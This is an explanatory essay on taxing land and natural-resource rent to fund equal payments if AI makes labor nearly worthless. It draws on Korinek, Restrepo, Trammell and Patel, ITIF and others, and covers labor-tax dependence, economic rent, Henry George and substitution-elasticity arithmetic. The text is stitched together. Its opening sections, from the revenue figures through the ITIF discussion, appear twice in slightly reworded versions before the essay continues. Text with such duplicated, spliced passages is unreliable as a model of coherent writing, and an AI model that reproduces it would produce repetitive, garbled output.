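# Taxing Land and Natural Resources to Share Income After AI Makes Labor Nearly Worthless

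## Land rent, resource rent and the taxes that would be lost with wages

One proposal for an economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) does nearly all paid work is to tax land and natural resources and pay the proceeds to everyone, either directly or through a public investment fund. Its supporters want to address two problems. Most households live on wages, their own or a relative's, and would need another source of income. Wages are also the largest tax base in rich countries, so governments would lose revenue just as many more people needed support. Korinek (2020) writes in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI* that "as the need for taxation rises, the ease of taxation declines." The paper starts from the extreme case, in which an extra worker adds less to output than the cost of the food, shelter and medicine needed to survive. People might still find some paid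 work, but they could not live on what they earned.

AI has not yet made labor nearly worthless, but it is improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. Findings on employment are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, while Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially.

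### How much public revenue depends on work

The share of US federal revenue that comes from taxing work depends on what counts as a tax on work. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, reports that individual income taxes and payroll taxes (the levies on wages that pay for Social Security and part of Medicare) supplied 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) excludes the income tax that people pay on dividends and business profits. Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49 percent, but roughly a fifth of the income tax falls on business and investment income, so taxes on work supply about three quarters of federal revenue. That figure still counts the tax on retirement income as a tax on work. *If AI Takes the Jobs,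 Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a later RAND brief, puts the share at about two thirds.

Most other rich countries rely on wages somewhat less for revenue, because they also have a value-added tax. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) covers all levels of government in the organization's 38 mostly rich members. On average, social security contributions made up 25.5 percent of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax another 23.7 percent, compared with 23.5 and 40.0 percent in the United States. Some of that income tax comes from pensions, savings and self-employment. In the 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) split income tax by source, the tax raised 8.6 percent of GDP on average, of which 6.0 points, or about 70 percent, came from employees' earnings. If that share holds for the average member, social security contributions and income tax on earnings together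 make up roughly 42 percent of all revenue. Property taxes of every kind, on buildings as well as land, make up 5.1 percent.

Governments' dependence on labor taxes is not declining. Higher revenue from these taxes raised average tax revenue in OECD countries to a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024 (OECD 2025).

Price and Suresh doubt that taxing the companies that own the machines would replace the lost taxes on wages at anything close to present rates. If a few firms control AI and charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match what the government now collects from labor. If many firms sell AI at close to its running cost, prices fall and there is little profit to tax. Companies can also move their intellectual property, and the resulting profit, to subsidiaries abroad. Taxing income that cannot be moved abroad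 or competed away, such as land rent, therefore looks attractive.

### What economic rent is

Economic rent is income above what is needed to bring something into use or keep it there. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of rent, which is what a tenant pays.

Suppose an office building in the middle of a city cost $10 million to build. Repairs and wear cost $400,000 a year, and investors need to earn another $600,000 a year for the investment to be just worth making, given its risk. That $600,000 is the normal return. The building therefore has to bring in $1 million a year, but tenants pay $1.6 million because the plot is close to a railway station and many customers. The extra $600,000 is economic rent. Because it comes from the location, it is also the land rent, which is what the site would earn in a year without its buildings and other improvements. If the city opens a second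 station and tenants become willing to pay $1.8 million, the land rent rises by $200,000 even though the owner has done nothing.

Now suppose the government takes $500,000 a year from this owner through a land value tax, a yearly tax on the value of a site, not counting the buildings on it. The building still earns its $1 million, so it stays up, and the plot stays where it is. If the government instead taxed each building $500,000, nobody would build the same offices at the edge of town, where tenants would pay only $1.1 million for them. A land value tax would not stop construction there, because a site with so little rent would owe little tax.

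Most taxes, like a tax on buildings, discourage what they tax. In *The Rent Tax Is Too Damn Low*, Jeffers (2022) gives the example of a 50-cent tax on a one-dollar apple. People who would have paid between $1.00 and $1.50 go without, so they lose the apple and the state collects nothing from them. Taxes on wages, consumption and investment cause similar losses because people can respond by working, buying or investing less. Landowners cannot respond to a land tax by making less land or moving it to a country with lower taxes.

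The same reasoning applies to incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends the money to the government. The tax has removed no offices from the market, so tenants near the station have as many alternatives as before and no reason to pay more if the owner tries to pass it on to them. In theory, then, the landowner bears the tax, and economists can check this prediction with Danish data.

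Natural resources work much the same way. Resource rent is what a natural resource earns above the full cost of extracting it, including a normal return on the investment. If a barrel of oil sells for $70, and finding, drilling and pumping it costs $30 with the normal return included, the resource rent is $40. But the supply of natural resources is less fixed than the supply of land. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, note that the known deposits of rare earths are fixed today, while further investment might uncover more. A tax that takes part of the $30 will therefore stop people from looking. Even the supply of land can grow somewhat, and Korinek mentions that New York City and Singapore have both spent resources on creating more.

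Despite the strong argument for taxing rent, governments raise little this way. Korinek and Lockwood blame the difficulty of telling rent apart from ordinary returns, along with politics. Someone has to decide how much of the $1.6 million came from the plot and how much from the building, and the owner has the most at stake in that decision. Korinek and Lockwood's first choice for an economy with little paid work is a tax on consumption, complemented by taxes on rent, which become more valuable as wages shrink.

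A government that collects rent can distribute it in equal cash payments, which Alaska calls dividends, or first invest it through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments held for the public. A fund that owns shares can keep producing income after an oil field runs dry.

### Paine, Ricardo and Henry George

The idea of paying everyone out of land rent is more than two centuries old. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone in common. In his view, farmers who cultivated a field owned the value they added but owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. Paine wanted to collect this rent when property passed to heirs, and to pay every person £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Rich and poor would both receive the money, because he regarded it as compensation for the loss of their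 share of the earth, not as charity.

Paine made a moral claim but did not explain where rent comes from. The English economist David Ricardo did so in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Farmers use the best land first. As the population grows, they have to cultivate worse land, and the price of grain must rise until it covers the cost of farming the worst field in use. Grain from the best fields sells at the same price but costs less to grow. Farmers compete for the good fields, so the difference goes to the landlord as rent. High grain prices therefore cause high rents, and Ricardo concluded that a tax on rent would fall entirely on landlords.

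Henry George, an American journalist, joined the two arguments in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He held that people own themselves and therefore own what their labor produces, a premise that Jeffers traces through later philosophers. Since nobody's labor produced the land, George argued that the state should leave wages and buildings untaxed and fund itself by taxing the rent of land. This program became known as the "single tax."

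In 1879, George also asked what would happen if labor-saving invention advanced until production needed no workers. He concluded that wages and interest would both fall to nothing and landowners would receive everything. That conclusion is far too simple, because the outcome depends heavily on how easily machines can substitute for land, and the results of modern models are more conditional. But his argument explains why people who expect AI to replace labor keep returning to him.

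### Whether wages will fall far enough to matter

This discussion is moot if labor keeps its place in the economy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued in May 2026 that labor will keep it. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* includes a calculation worth examining.

ITIF's calculation starts from 2023, when the labor share, the part of national income paid for work, was 57 percent in the United States and tax revenue was about $4.7 trillion. It assumes that the economy grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, and that the government loses 17 cents, based on the average tax rate on labor income, for each dollar workers lose, with nothing replacing that revenue. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion, the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent in a single year, and growth alone would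 restore revenue by the second year. For revenue to stay below that level for a decade, the share would have to fall to about 47 percent in the second year and roughly 21 percent by the tenth. By comparison, ITIF finds that the labor share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year over 73 years.

ITIF's arithmetic is correct, and in one respect it understates ITIF's own case, because it treats income that passes from workers to owners as if owners paid no tax on it. However, ITIF compares dollars in the tenth year with dollars at the start, without adjusting for an economy that is by then about one and a half times as large. Revenue that stayed flat in dollars would be a third smaller relative to the economy, while the cost of hospitals, schools and pensions would have kept rising. ITIF's own rates also imply a large loss in the extreme case where wages disappear. Labor's 57 percent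 share of GDP, taxed at 17 percent, yields nearly 10 percent of GDP, which is more than half of what the federal government collects.

In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) report the budget balance as a share of the economy, which is the better measure. In their model of the European Union, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 percent in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, but the deficit widens by nearly one percent of value added (roughly GDP) because income shifts from labor to capital, which European governments tax more lightly. The result assumes that public services expand by 11.3 percent as richer households demand more of them. If governments held services fixed in real terms, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 percent of value added.

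American projections have the same weak point. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate that half a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year would leave federal debt lower by 39 percent of GDP after three decades. About 30 of those points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. So ITIF is probably right that a moderate AI boom would bring in more dollars. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab expect up to $216 billion more federal revenue by 2030 if growth is rapid, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). It is much less clear whether those dollars would pay for what voters expect from a richer country.

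Beneath the arithmetic lies a historical argument, and I doubt any spreadsheet can settle it.

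## Land rent, resource rent and the taxes that would be lost with wages

One proposal for an economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) does nearly all paid work is to tax land and natural resources and pay the proceeds to everyone, either directly or through a public investment fund. Supporters want to address two problems. Most households live on their own or a relative's wages and would need another source of income. Wages are also rich countries' largest tax base, so governments would lose revenue just as many more people needed support. Korinek (2020) writes in *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI* that "as the need for taxation rises, the ease of taxation declines." The essay starts from the extreme case in which an extra worker adds less to output than the cost of the food, shelter and medicine needed to keep that worker alive. People might still earn some money,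 but not enough to live on.

AI has not made labor nearly worthless yet, but it is improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in November 2026. Studies of employment disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, while Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially.

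### How much public revenue depends on work

The share of US federal revenue that comes from taxing work depends on what counts as a tax on work. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, reports that individual income taxes and payroll taxes (the levies on wages that pay for Social Security and part of Medicare) supplied 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. But people also pay income tax on dividends and business profits. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) starts with payroll taxes at about 36 percent of federal revenue and individual income taxes at about 49 percent, then subtracts the roughly one fifth of income tax that falls on business and investment income, which leaves about three quarters of federal revenue. That figure still treats the tax on retirement income as a tax on work. *If AI Takes the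 Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a later RAND brief, puts the share at about two thirds.

Most other rich countries rely on taxing wages somewhat less than the United States does, because they also have a value-added tax. Across the OECD's 38 mostly rich members, social security contributions made up an average of 25.5 percent of tax revenue at all levels of government in 2023, and personal income tax another 23.7 percent (OECD, *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*, 2025). The American figures were 23.5 and 40.0 percent. Some income tax comes from pensions, savings and self-employment. In the 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) split income tax by source, the tax raised an average of 8.6 percent of GDP, and employees' earnings accounted for 6.0 of that, or about 70 percent. If the same share holds for the average member, taxes on work make up roughly 42 percent of all revenue.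 Property taxes of every kind, on buildings as well as land, make up 5.1 percent.

Governments' dependence on labor taxes is not declining. Higher revenue from these taxes raised the average tax take to a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, according to the OECD (2025).

Price and Suresh doubt that a tax on the companies that own the machines, the obvious replacement for taxes on wages, would fill the gap at anything like present rates. If a few firms control AI and charge monopoly prices, most of the lost wages become profit, but the corporate tax rate would still have to roughly double to match what the government now takes from labor. If many firms instead sell AI at close to its running cost, prices fall and there is little profit to tax. Companies can also move their intellectual property, and the profit that goes with it, to subsidiaries abroad. These problems explain the interest in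 a tax base that companies cannot move and competition does not shrink.

### What economic rent is

Economists use "economic rent" to mean income above what it takes to bring something into use or keep it there, a narrower sense than the everyday one of what a tenant pays.

Suppose an office building that cost $10 million stands on a plot in the middle of a city. Repairs and wear come to $400,000 a year, and investors will fund a building like this only if it earns them another $600,000 a year. That $600,000 is the normal return, which is just enough, allowing for risk, to make the investment worth making. The building therefore needs to bring in $1 million a year. Tenants pay $1.6 million because the plot is close to a railway station and many customers. The remaining $600,000 is economic rent. Because it comes from the location, it is also the land rent, meaning what the site would earn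 in a year without its buildings and other improvements. If the city opens a second station and tenants become willing to pay $1.8 million, the land rent rises by $200,000 without any effort by the owner.

Suppose the government takes $500,000 a year from this owner through a land value tax, a yearly tax on the value of a site, excluding any buildings on it. The building still earns its $1 million, so it stays up, and the plot cannot be moved. If the government instead taxed each building $500,000, nobody would build at the edge of town, where tenants would pay only $1.1 million for the same offices. A land value tax would not discourage building there, because sites with so little land rent would owe little tax.

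Most taxes, like a tax on buildings, discourage what they tax. *The Rent Tax Is Too Damn Low* (Jeffers, 2022) gives the example of a 50-cent tax on a one-dollar apple. People who would have paid between $1.00 and $1.50 go without the apple, and the state collects nothing from them. Taxes on wages, consumption and investment cause similar losses because people can respond by working, buying or investing less. Landowners cannot respond to a land tax by making less land or moving it to a country with lower taxes.

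The same reasoning applies to incidence, which means who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who pays it to the government. In theory, the owner by the station cannot pass the tax on to tenants, because it has removed no offices from the market. Tenants have as many alternatives as before and no reason to pay more. The tax should therefore fall on whoever owns the land, a prediction economists can check with Danish data.

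Natural resources work in much the same way. Resource rent is what a natural resource earns above the full cost of extracting it, including a normal return on the investment. If a barrel of oil sells for $70, and finding, drilling and pumping it costs $30 including the normal return, the resource rent is $40. The analogy with land is imperfect, though. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the known deposits of rare earths are fixed at any one time, but further investment might discover more. A tax that takes part of the $30 will therefore stop people from looking. The supply of land isn't completely fixed either. Korinek mentions that New York City and Singapore have both spent resources on creating more of it.

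Governments raise little from taxes on rent despite the argument for them. Korinek and Lockwood attribute this to politics and the difficulty of telling rent apart from ordinary returns. Someone has to decide how much of the $1.6 million came from the plot and how much from the building, and the owner has the most at stake in that decision. For an economy with little paid work, Korinek and Lockwood's first choice is a tax on consumption, with taxes on rent as a complement that becomes more valuable as wages shrink.

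A government that collects rent can hand it out in equal cash payments, which Alaska calls dividends, or first invest it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments held for the public. A fund that owns shares can keep providing income after an oil field runs dry.

### Paine, Ricardo and Henry George

The idea of paying everyone out of land rent is more than two centuries old. Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone in common. Farmers who cultivated land had a right to the value they added, but they owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. Paine wanted to collect this rent when property passed to heirs, and to pay every person £15 on turning 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Rich and poor alike would receive the money, because Paine regarded it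 as compensation for a lost inheritance, not charity.

Paine made a moral claim but did not explain why some land earns more than other land. The English economist David Ricardo explained this in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Farmers use the best land first. As the population grows, they must farm worse land, and the price of grain must rise until it covers the cost of farming the worst field in use. Grain from the best fields sells at the same price but costs less to grow. Farmers compete for those fields and bid up the rent until the landlord receives the difference. High grain prices therefore cause high rents, and Ricardo concluded that a tax on rent would fall entirely on landlords.

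Henry George, an American journalist, joined the two arguments in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He held that people own themselves and therefore what their labor produces, but that nobody's labor produced the land. He concluded that the state should leave wages and buildings untaxed and fund itself from the rent of land, a program that became known as the "single tax."

George also asked what would happen if labor-saving inventions advanced until production needed no workers. He concluded that wages and interest would both fall to zero and landowners would receive everything. That conclusion was too quick, because the result depends heavily on how easily machines can substitute for land, and modern models give more conditional answers. Still, his 1879 argument helps explain why people who expect AI to replace labor keep returning to him.

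### Whether wages will fall far enough to matter

This discussion matters only if labor loses its place in the economy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued in May 2026 that labor will keep its place. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* includes a calculation worth examining.

ITIF's calculation starts from 2023, when the labor share, the part of national income that pays for work, was 57 percent in the United States, and puts tax revenue at about $4.7 trillion. It assumes that the economy grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, and that the government loses 17 cents, the average tax rate on labor income, for each dollar workers lose, with nothing to replace it. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion, the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent in a single year, and growth alone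 would bring revenue back by the second year. For revenue to stay below that level for a decade, the share would have to fall to about 47 percent in the second year and keep falling to roughly 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF compares this with an average fall of 0.1 percent a year over 73 years.

ITIF's arithmetic is correct, and it even understates ITIF's case by assuming that owners pay no tax on income that shifts to them from workers. But ITIF compares revenue in dollars at the start with revenue in the tenth year, when the economy is about one and a half times as large. If revenue stayed flat, it would be a third smaller relative to the economy, while the cost of hospitals, schools and pensions would have kept rising. ITIF's own rates also imply a large loss in the extreme case. A 57 percent labor share taxed at 17 percent yields nearly 10 percent of GDP, which is more than half of what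 the federal government collects.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, compare the budget with the size of the economy, which is the better measure. In their model of the European Union, machines take over another 5 of every 100 tasks in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. Output grows by 12 percent, yet the deficit widens by nearly one percent of value added (roughly GDP), because income shifts from labor to capital, which European governments tax more lightly. This assumes that public services expand by 11.3 percent because richer households demand more of them. If governments held services fixed in real terms, the deficit would shrink by 1.5 percent of value added.

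American projections have the same weakness. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that an extra half percentage point of productivity growth a year would leave federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after three decades. About 30 of those points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. ITIF is probably right that a moderate AI boom would bring in more dollars. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab expect up to $216 billion more federal revenue by 2030 if growth is rapid, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). It is much less clear that the extra revenue would pay for what voters expect from a richer country.

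ITIF's case rests on history. Earlier machines displaced workers who then found other jobs, some of which the machines had created, and the labor share stayed largely between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023. That pattern depended on people always doing something better than the machines. An AI that could learn the new jobs as quickly as the displaced workers would break it. No such break is visible in the national accounts so far. The American labor share had reached a record low by September 2026, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

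ITIF also objects that shifting taxes from labor to capital would discourage investment in AI and research. This objection has some force against a higher tax on data centers or corporate profits, but much less against a tax on the land under a data center, because the owner owes the same amount whether the site is full of servers or empty. The remaining sections examine the case in which the labor share does collapse, which ITIF considers close to impossible.

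## What economic models say happens to land and resource income when labor loses value

ITIF doubts that labor's share of income will collapse, but several economists have worked out what would follow if it did. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, labor's share of income falls toward zero, even though people can still find work and earn a wage.

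In this argument, the price of computing limits wages. Suppose computers can do an accountant's job with 10 units of computing power, and each unit adds $4 an hour to output wherever firms use it. No firm will pay the accountant more than $40 an hour, because it could rent the computing power for that much. Competition between firms keeps the wage close to $40, because hiring the accountant frees 10 units for other uses. As the economy adds computers, the accountant still earns $40 an hour, but total output grows, so the wage becomes an ever smaller share of it.

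Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and crafts, which does not. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may never be automated. Those jobs cannot keep labor's share of income from falling, because people keep them only while their wages are lower than the cost of the computing power needed to automate them.

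By Restrepo's figures, the limit is a long way off. He cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second in 2023, and that a human brain can perform between 10^15 and 10^18. On that basis, eight billion brains had between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all the computers. But he also cites a figure of 10^54 for what computers might one day reach, which would make all human brainpower negligible by comparison.

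Restrepo also assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, which other economists dispute. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind described an experiment in which people offered much more for a one-off art print by a person than for one by an AI. If rich societies come to spend most of their money on things people value for being made by humans, wages keep a large share of income. Philip Trammell of the research group Epoch AI thought this less likely in the same interview. He suggested that a Mongolian of the distant past might have expected people to get their fill of horses and yogurt and then spend everything on singers, but people found new things to buy instead.

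In Restrepo's model, AI does not make workers as a group poorer. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AI and produced exactly as people did before AI, they would earn the old wages. If workers outside the zone earned less, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive economy it would already have happened. Wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

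### Competing with machines for land

The people in that zone would have to outbid data centers and robot factories for the fields, water and electricity they need. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if such finite resources matter. Wages can then fall, possibly below the cost of survival, at which point Korinek calls labor redundant. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described this danger in 2019, and Matthew Barnett discussed it again in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI.

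As more machines are built to share a fixed supply of land and the same energy, each additional one adds less to output than the one before. A worker who does the same job as a machine cannot charge more than the machine costs, so the wage falls too. Meanwhile, the machines' owners bid up the rent of the land that grows the worker's food. Korinek quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human workers would lose their importance as farm horses had after the tractor, when horses could still pull a plow but their feed cost more than the plowing was worth.

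Landowners gain from the scarcity that hurts workers. Korinek reasons that new technology raises total output, so if workers lose, the owners of something else must gain more than the workers lost. His first example is land in crowded places such as Silicon Valley and New York City. Restrepo similarly argues that the sum of wages and land rent still rises even if wages alone fall. He finds this reassuring because people own the land just as they own their labor.

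People do not own land equally. A farmer beside a new data center may gain more in rent than they lose in wages because of AI, while a tenant in the next town earns less and pays more for housing. A land tax that funds equal payments to everyone would pass part of the farmer's gain to the tenant.

### How land's share moves as capital multiplies

How much landowners gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Growing lettuce on stacked shelves under lamps, for example, replaces land with equipment. The elasticity between land and capital, called s here, is high when many such options exist.

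Suppose that labor has dropped out of production and that output Y comes only from land F and capital K, which includes computers and robots. Economists often write this as

Y = (a K^r + b F^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

and a and b are constants. In a competitive market each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Capital's total income then works out at a K^r Y^(1−r), and land's at b F^r Y^(1−r). Dividing land's income by capital's gives

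land's share / capital's share = (b/a) × (F/K)^((s−1)/s).

As capital accumulates, F/K falls. If s is above 1, the exponent is positive and land's share shrinks. If s is below 1, the exponent is negative and land's share grows, because land has become scarce relative to capital and capital is a poor substitute for it. If s is 1, the exponent is zero and the shares stay constant.

If land starts with 5 percent of income and capital with 95 percent, the ratio of land's share to capital's is about 0.053. When capital grows tenfold and s = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio rises tenfold to 0.53 and land's share reaches about 34 percent. With s = 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio falls by a factor of the square root of ten and land's share drops to about 1.6 percent. Assuming no improvement in technology, the same equation gives total output, total land rent and the pay of a worker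 whom a fixed quantity of machinery could replace, each relative to its starting level.

| s | Land's share of income | Total output | Total land rent | Pay of a replaceable worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 6.9 times | 48 times | 52% lower |
| 1 | 5% | 8.9 times | 8.9 times | 11% lower |
| 2 | 1.6% | 9.3 times | 3.1 times | 3% lower |

With s = 0.5, a plot that once rented for a day's wages rents for a hundred days' wages, which illustrates the subsistence problem. Total land rent rises in all three cases. Even with s = 2, it triples, because the economy grows ninefold while land's share of income falls by two thirds.

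Nobody has measured s for an economy that machines run, since none exists. Economists have often measured how easily capital replaces labor. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. That result is about workers and machines, so it can't be used as an estimate for land and machines.

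History is only weak evidence about s. Trammell and Patel put the share of natural resources in world income at no more than about 5 percent, much less than in the distant past, although the capital stock has multiplied many times since. Taken at face value, that decline implies an s above 1. But better seeds and fertilizer also made each acre yield more, which has the same effect in the formula as adding land. Future inventions will complicate the forecast in the same way, because a solar panel that produces twice the power per acre counts as more land, while a chip that does twice the work for the same money counts as more capital.

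### Why a tax on a fixed factor does no harm

Korinek and Lockwood avoid this uncertainty by setting s to 1. In their economy without labor, Y = A K^g F^(1−g), where A is productivity, K is capital that people can produce more of, F is a fixed factor (an input whose quantity nobody can increase, such as land) and g is a number between 0 and 1. The fixed factor always earns the fraction 1 − g of income. With g = 0.95, for example, land earns 5 percent of income however many robots the economy has. The model therefore can't forecast land's share, but it does show how to tax land.

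A land tax changes neither the amount of land nor the reward for saving, whereas a tax on the return to capital reduces that reward. Someone who invests $100 at 5 percent has $105 a year later, but only $103 if the government takes 40 percent of the return. Some people will spend the $100 instead, and the economy will build fewer machines. A landowner owes the same tax on land rent no matter how much they save.

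How high should the tax go? Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government divides the revenue equally and cannot tax consumption beyond a certain rate. Their condition for the best tax on F is

Cov(u′(c), f) = 0.

Here u′(c) is the value of one more dollar to a person who consumes c, a value that is higher for poorer people, and f is how much of the fixed factor that person owns. Cov is covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together.

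Suppose one person owns 10 acres that each earn $1,000 a year, and another owns none. Raising the tax by one percentage point takes $100 from the owner and gives each person $50, so the person without land gains $50 and the owner loses $50. If the person without land is poorer, the money does them more good, the covariance between owning land and needing money is negative, and the rate should rise further. It should stop rising only when people who own more land no longer tend to need money less. If landowners also hold most of the company shares, that may never happen, and the best rate is then as high as the government can manage.

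In practice, the tax rate on land rent will be less than 100 percent. Trammell and Patel point out that if an acre can rent for at most $1,000, nobody will want to own it if the yearly tax is $1,100. A government that aims for the whole rent will set the tax above the rent whenever it values a plot too highly.

The opposite error is to treat capital as land. Korinek and Lockwood list radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets as possible fixed factors of an AI economy, with the same caution as for rare earths. They also consider a government that cannot tell fixed factors from capital and has to tax both at one rate, as an ordinary property tax does with a house and its plot. The best single rate is higher than the best rate on capital alone, because the part that falls on land raises money without discouraging economic activity. The difference is larger when land earns more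 of total income and when fewer people own it. The part that falls on capital still slows growth, and the government could avoid that loss by valuing land separately and taxing it on its own.

### Land taxes compared with taxes on consumption and capital

A consumption tax can take the same income when people spend it. Suppose a landowner receives $100 in rent. Under a 100 percent consumption tax, goods priced at $1 before tax cost $2, so the $100 buys $50 worth of goods. Under a 50 percent tax on rent, the owner keeps $50 and buys the same goods. In general, a consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on income from the fixed factor.

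For the match to hold for everyone, Korinek and Lockwood have to add a one-time tax on existing capital at the same rate, 50 percent in this example. This is because a consumption tax halves what people can buy with their savings as well as with their rent. An explicit tax of that size on capital would look like confiscation, and savers would fear another one. A consumption tax reduces the value of savings by the same amount less visibly, which is a large part of its appeal as a source of revenue.

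A land tax without the levy on capital would raise much less money. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a flat consumption tax of 37.5 percent would raise as much as American governments now collect, about 25 percent of GDP. If land earned 5 percent of GDP, a tax that took all of that income would raise a fifth as much.

Land taxes do better where consumption taxes run into limits. High consumption taxes encourage evasion and push people toward untaxed alternatives, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. The problem is much worse in a later stage that Korinek and Lockwood describe, in which a few owners, or the AI systems themselves, put most income into more machines or other projects of their own. A consumption tax then collects very little, so Korinek and Lockwood turn to a direct tax on AI capital. In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly rate equals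 the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. A higher rate would raise consumption today but shrink the stock of machines that supports later consumption.

Taxes on rent work the same way at this stage as before, because a data center occupies a site even if its owner never buys anything. Korinek and Lockwood accept rates approaching 100 percent on income that is purely rent.

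Capital taxes reach far more income than land taxes, but investors can move their money abroad. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal holdings in two countries who, after one raises its tax on capital, puts all new money into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after around a decade. At a return of 100 percent, which a fully automated economy might offer, this takes no more than a year. They conclude that a tax on capital needs an agreement among many governments. A single country can tax its own land without such an agreement because land cannot move.

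In a reply to Trammell and Patel, Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht points out that savers can escape even a worldwide tax on capital by saving less. If they insist on a certain return after tax, firms have to pay them more before tax, and wages fall to cover the difference. As long as people still earn wages, a tax meant to help workers could therefore hurt them. Albrecht passes on the economist Basil Halperin's suggestion that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

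### How long land's share could stay small

Trammell and Patel accept the usual case for taxing land but doubt that the tax would raise enough. A tax on natural resources cannot collect more than the resources earn, and they expect resources' share of total income to approach 100 percent only when people have filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. Until then, "it may stay low for a long time." Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of it. Builders of solar farms and factories have plenty of cheap land available before land becomes scarce.

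Trammell and Patel's 5 percent leaves out urban land, which would make the figure much higher. City land is valuable because it is close to other people, and they expect this advantage to matter less when robots do the work and factories can go anywhere. That may be true of factories and offices, but it is less obvious for homes, because people may still want to live near one another after they stop commuting. Trammell and Patel themselves imagine extremely rich people bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach.

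Other economists expect machines to be the scarce input. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model production as needing physical equipment, including computers and robots, and instructions, which come from people or AI software. Because software is easy to copy, instructions become abundant once AI can do all the thinking, and output then depends on how much equipment there is. Equipment's share of income approaches 100 percent, while the shares of labor and software approach zero.

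Growiec and colleagues then compare how much different policies would reduce income inequality. Giving everyone a stake in capital does well, as does taxing capital to fund equal payments. A tax on the output of AI models loses its effect in the long run because software eventually earns so little. Land and energy taxes fall in between. Growiec and colleagues describe their effect as weaker or less robust, as they do for consumption taxes.

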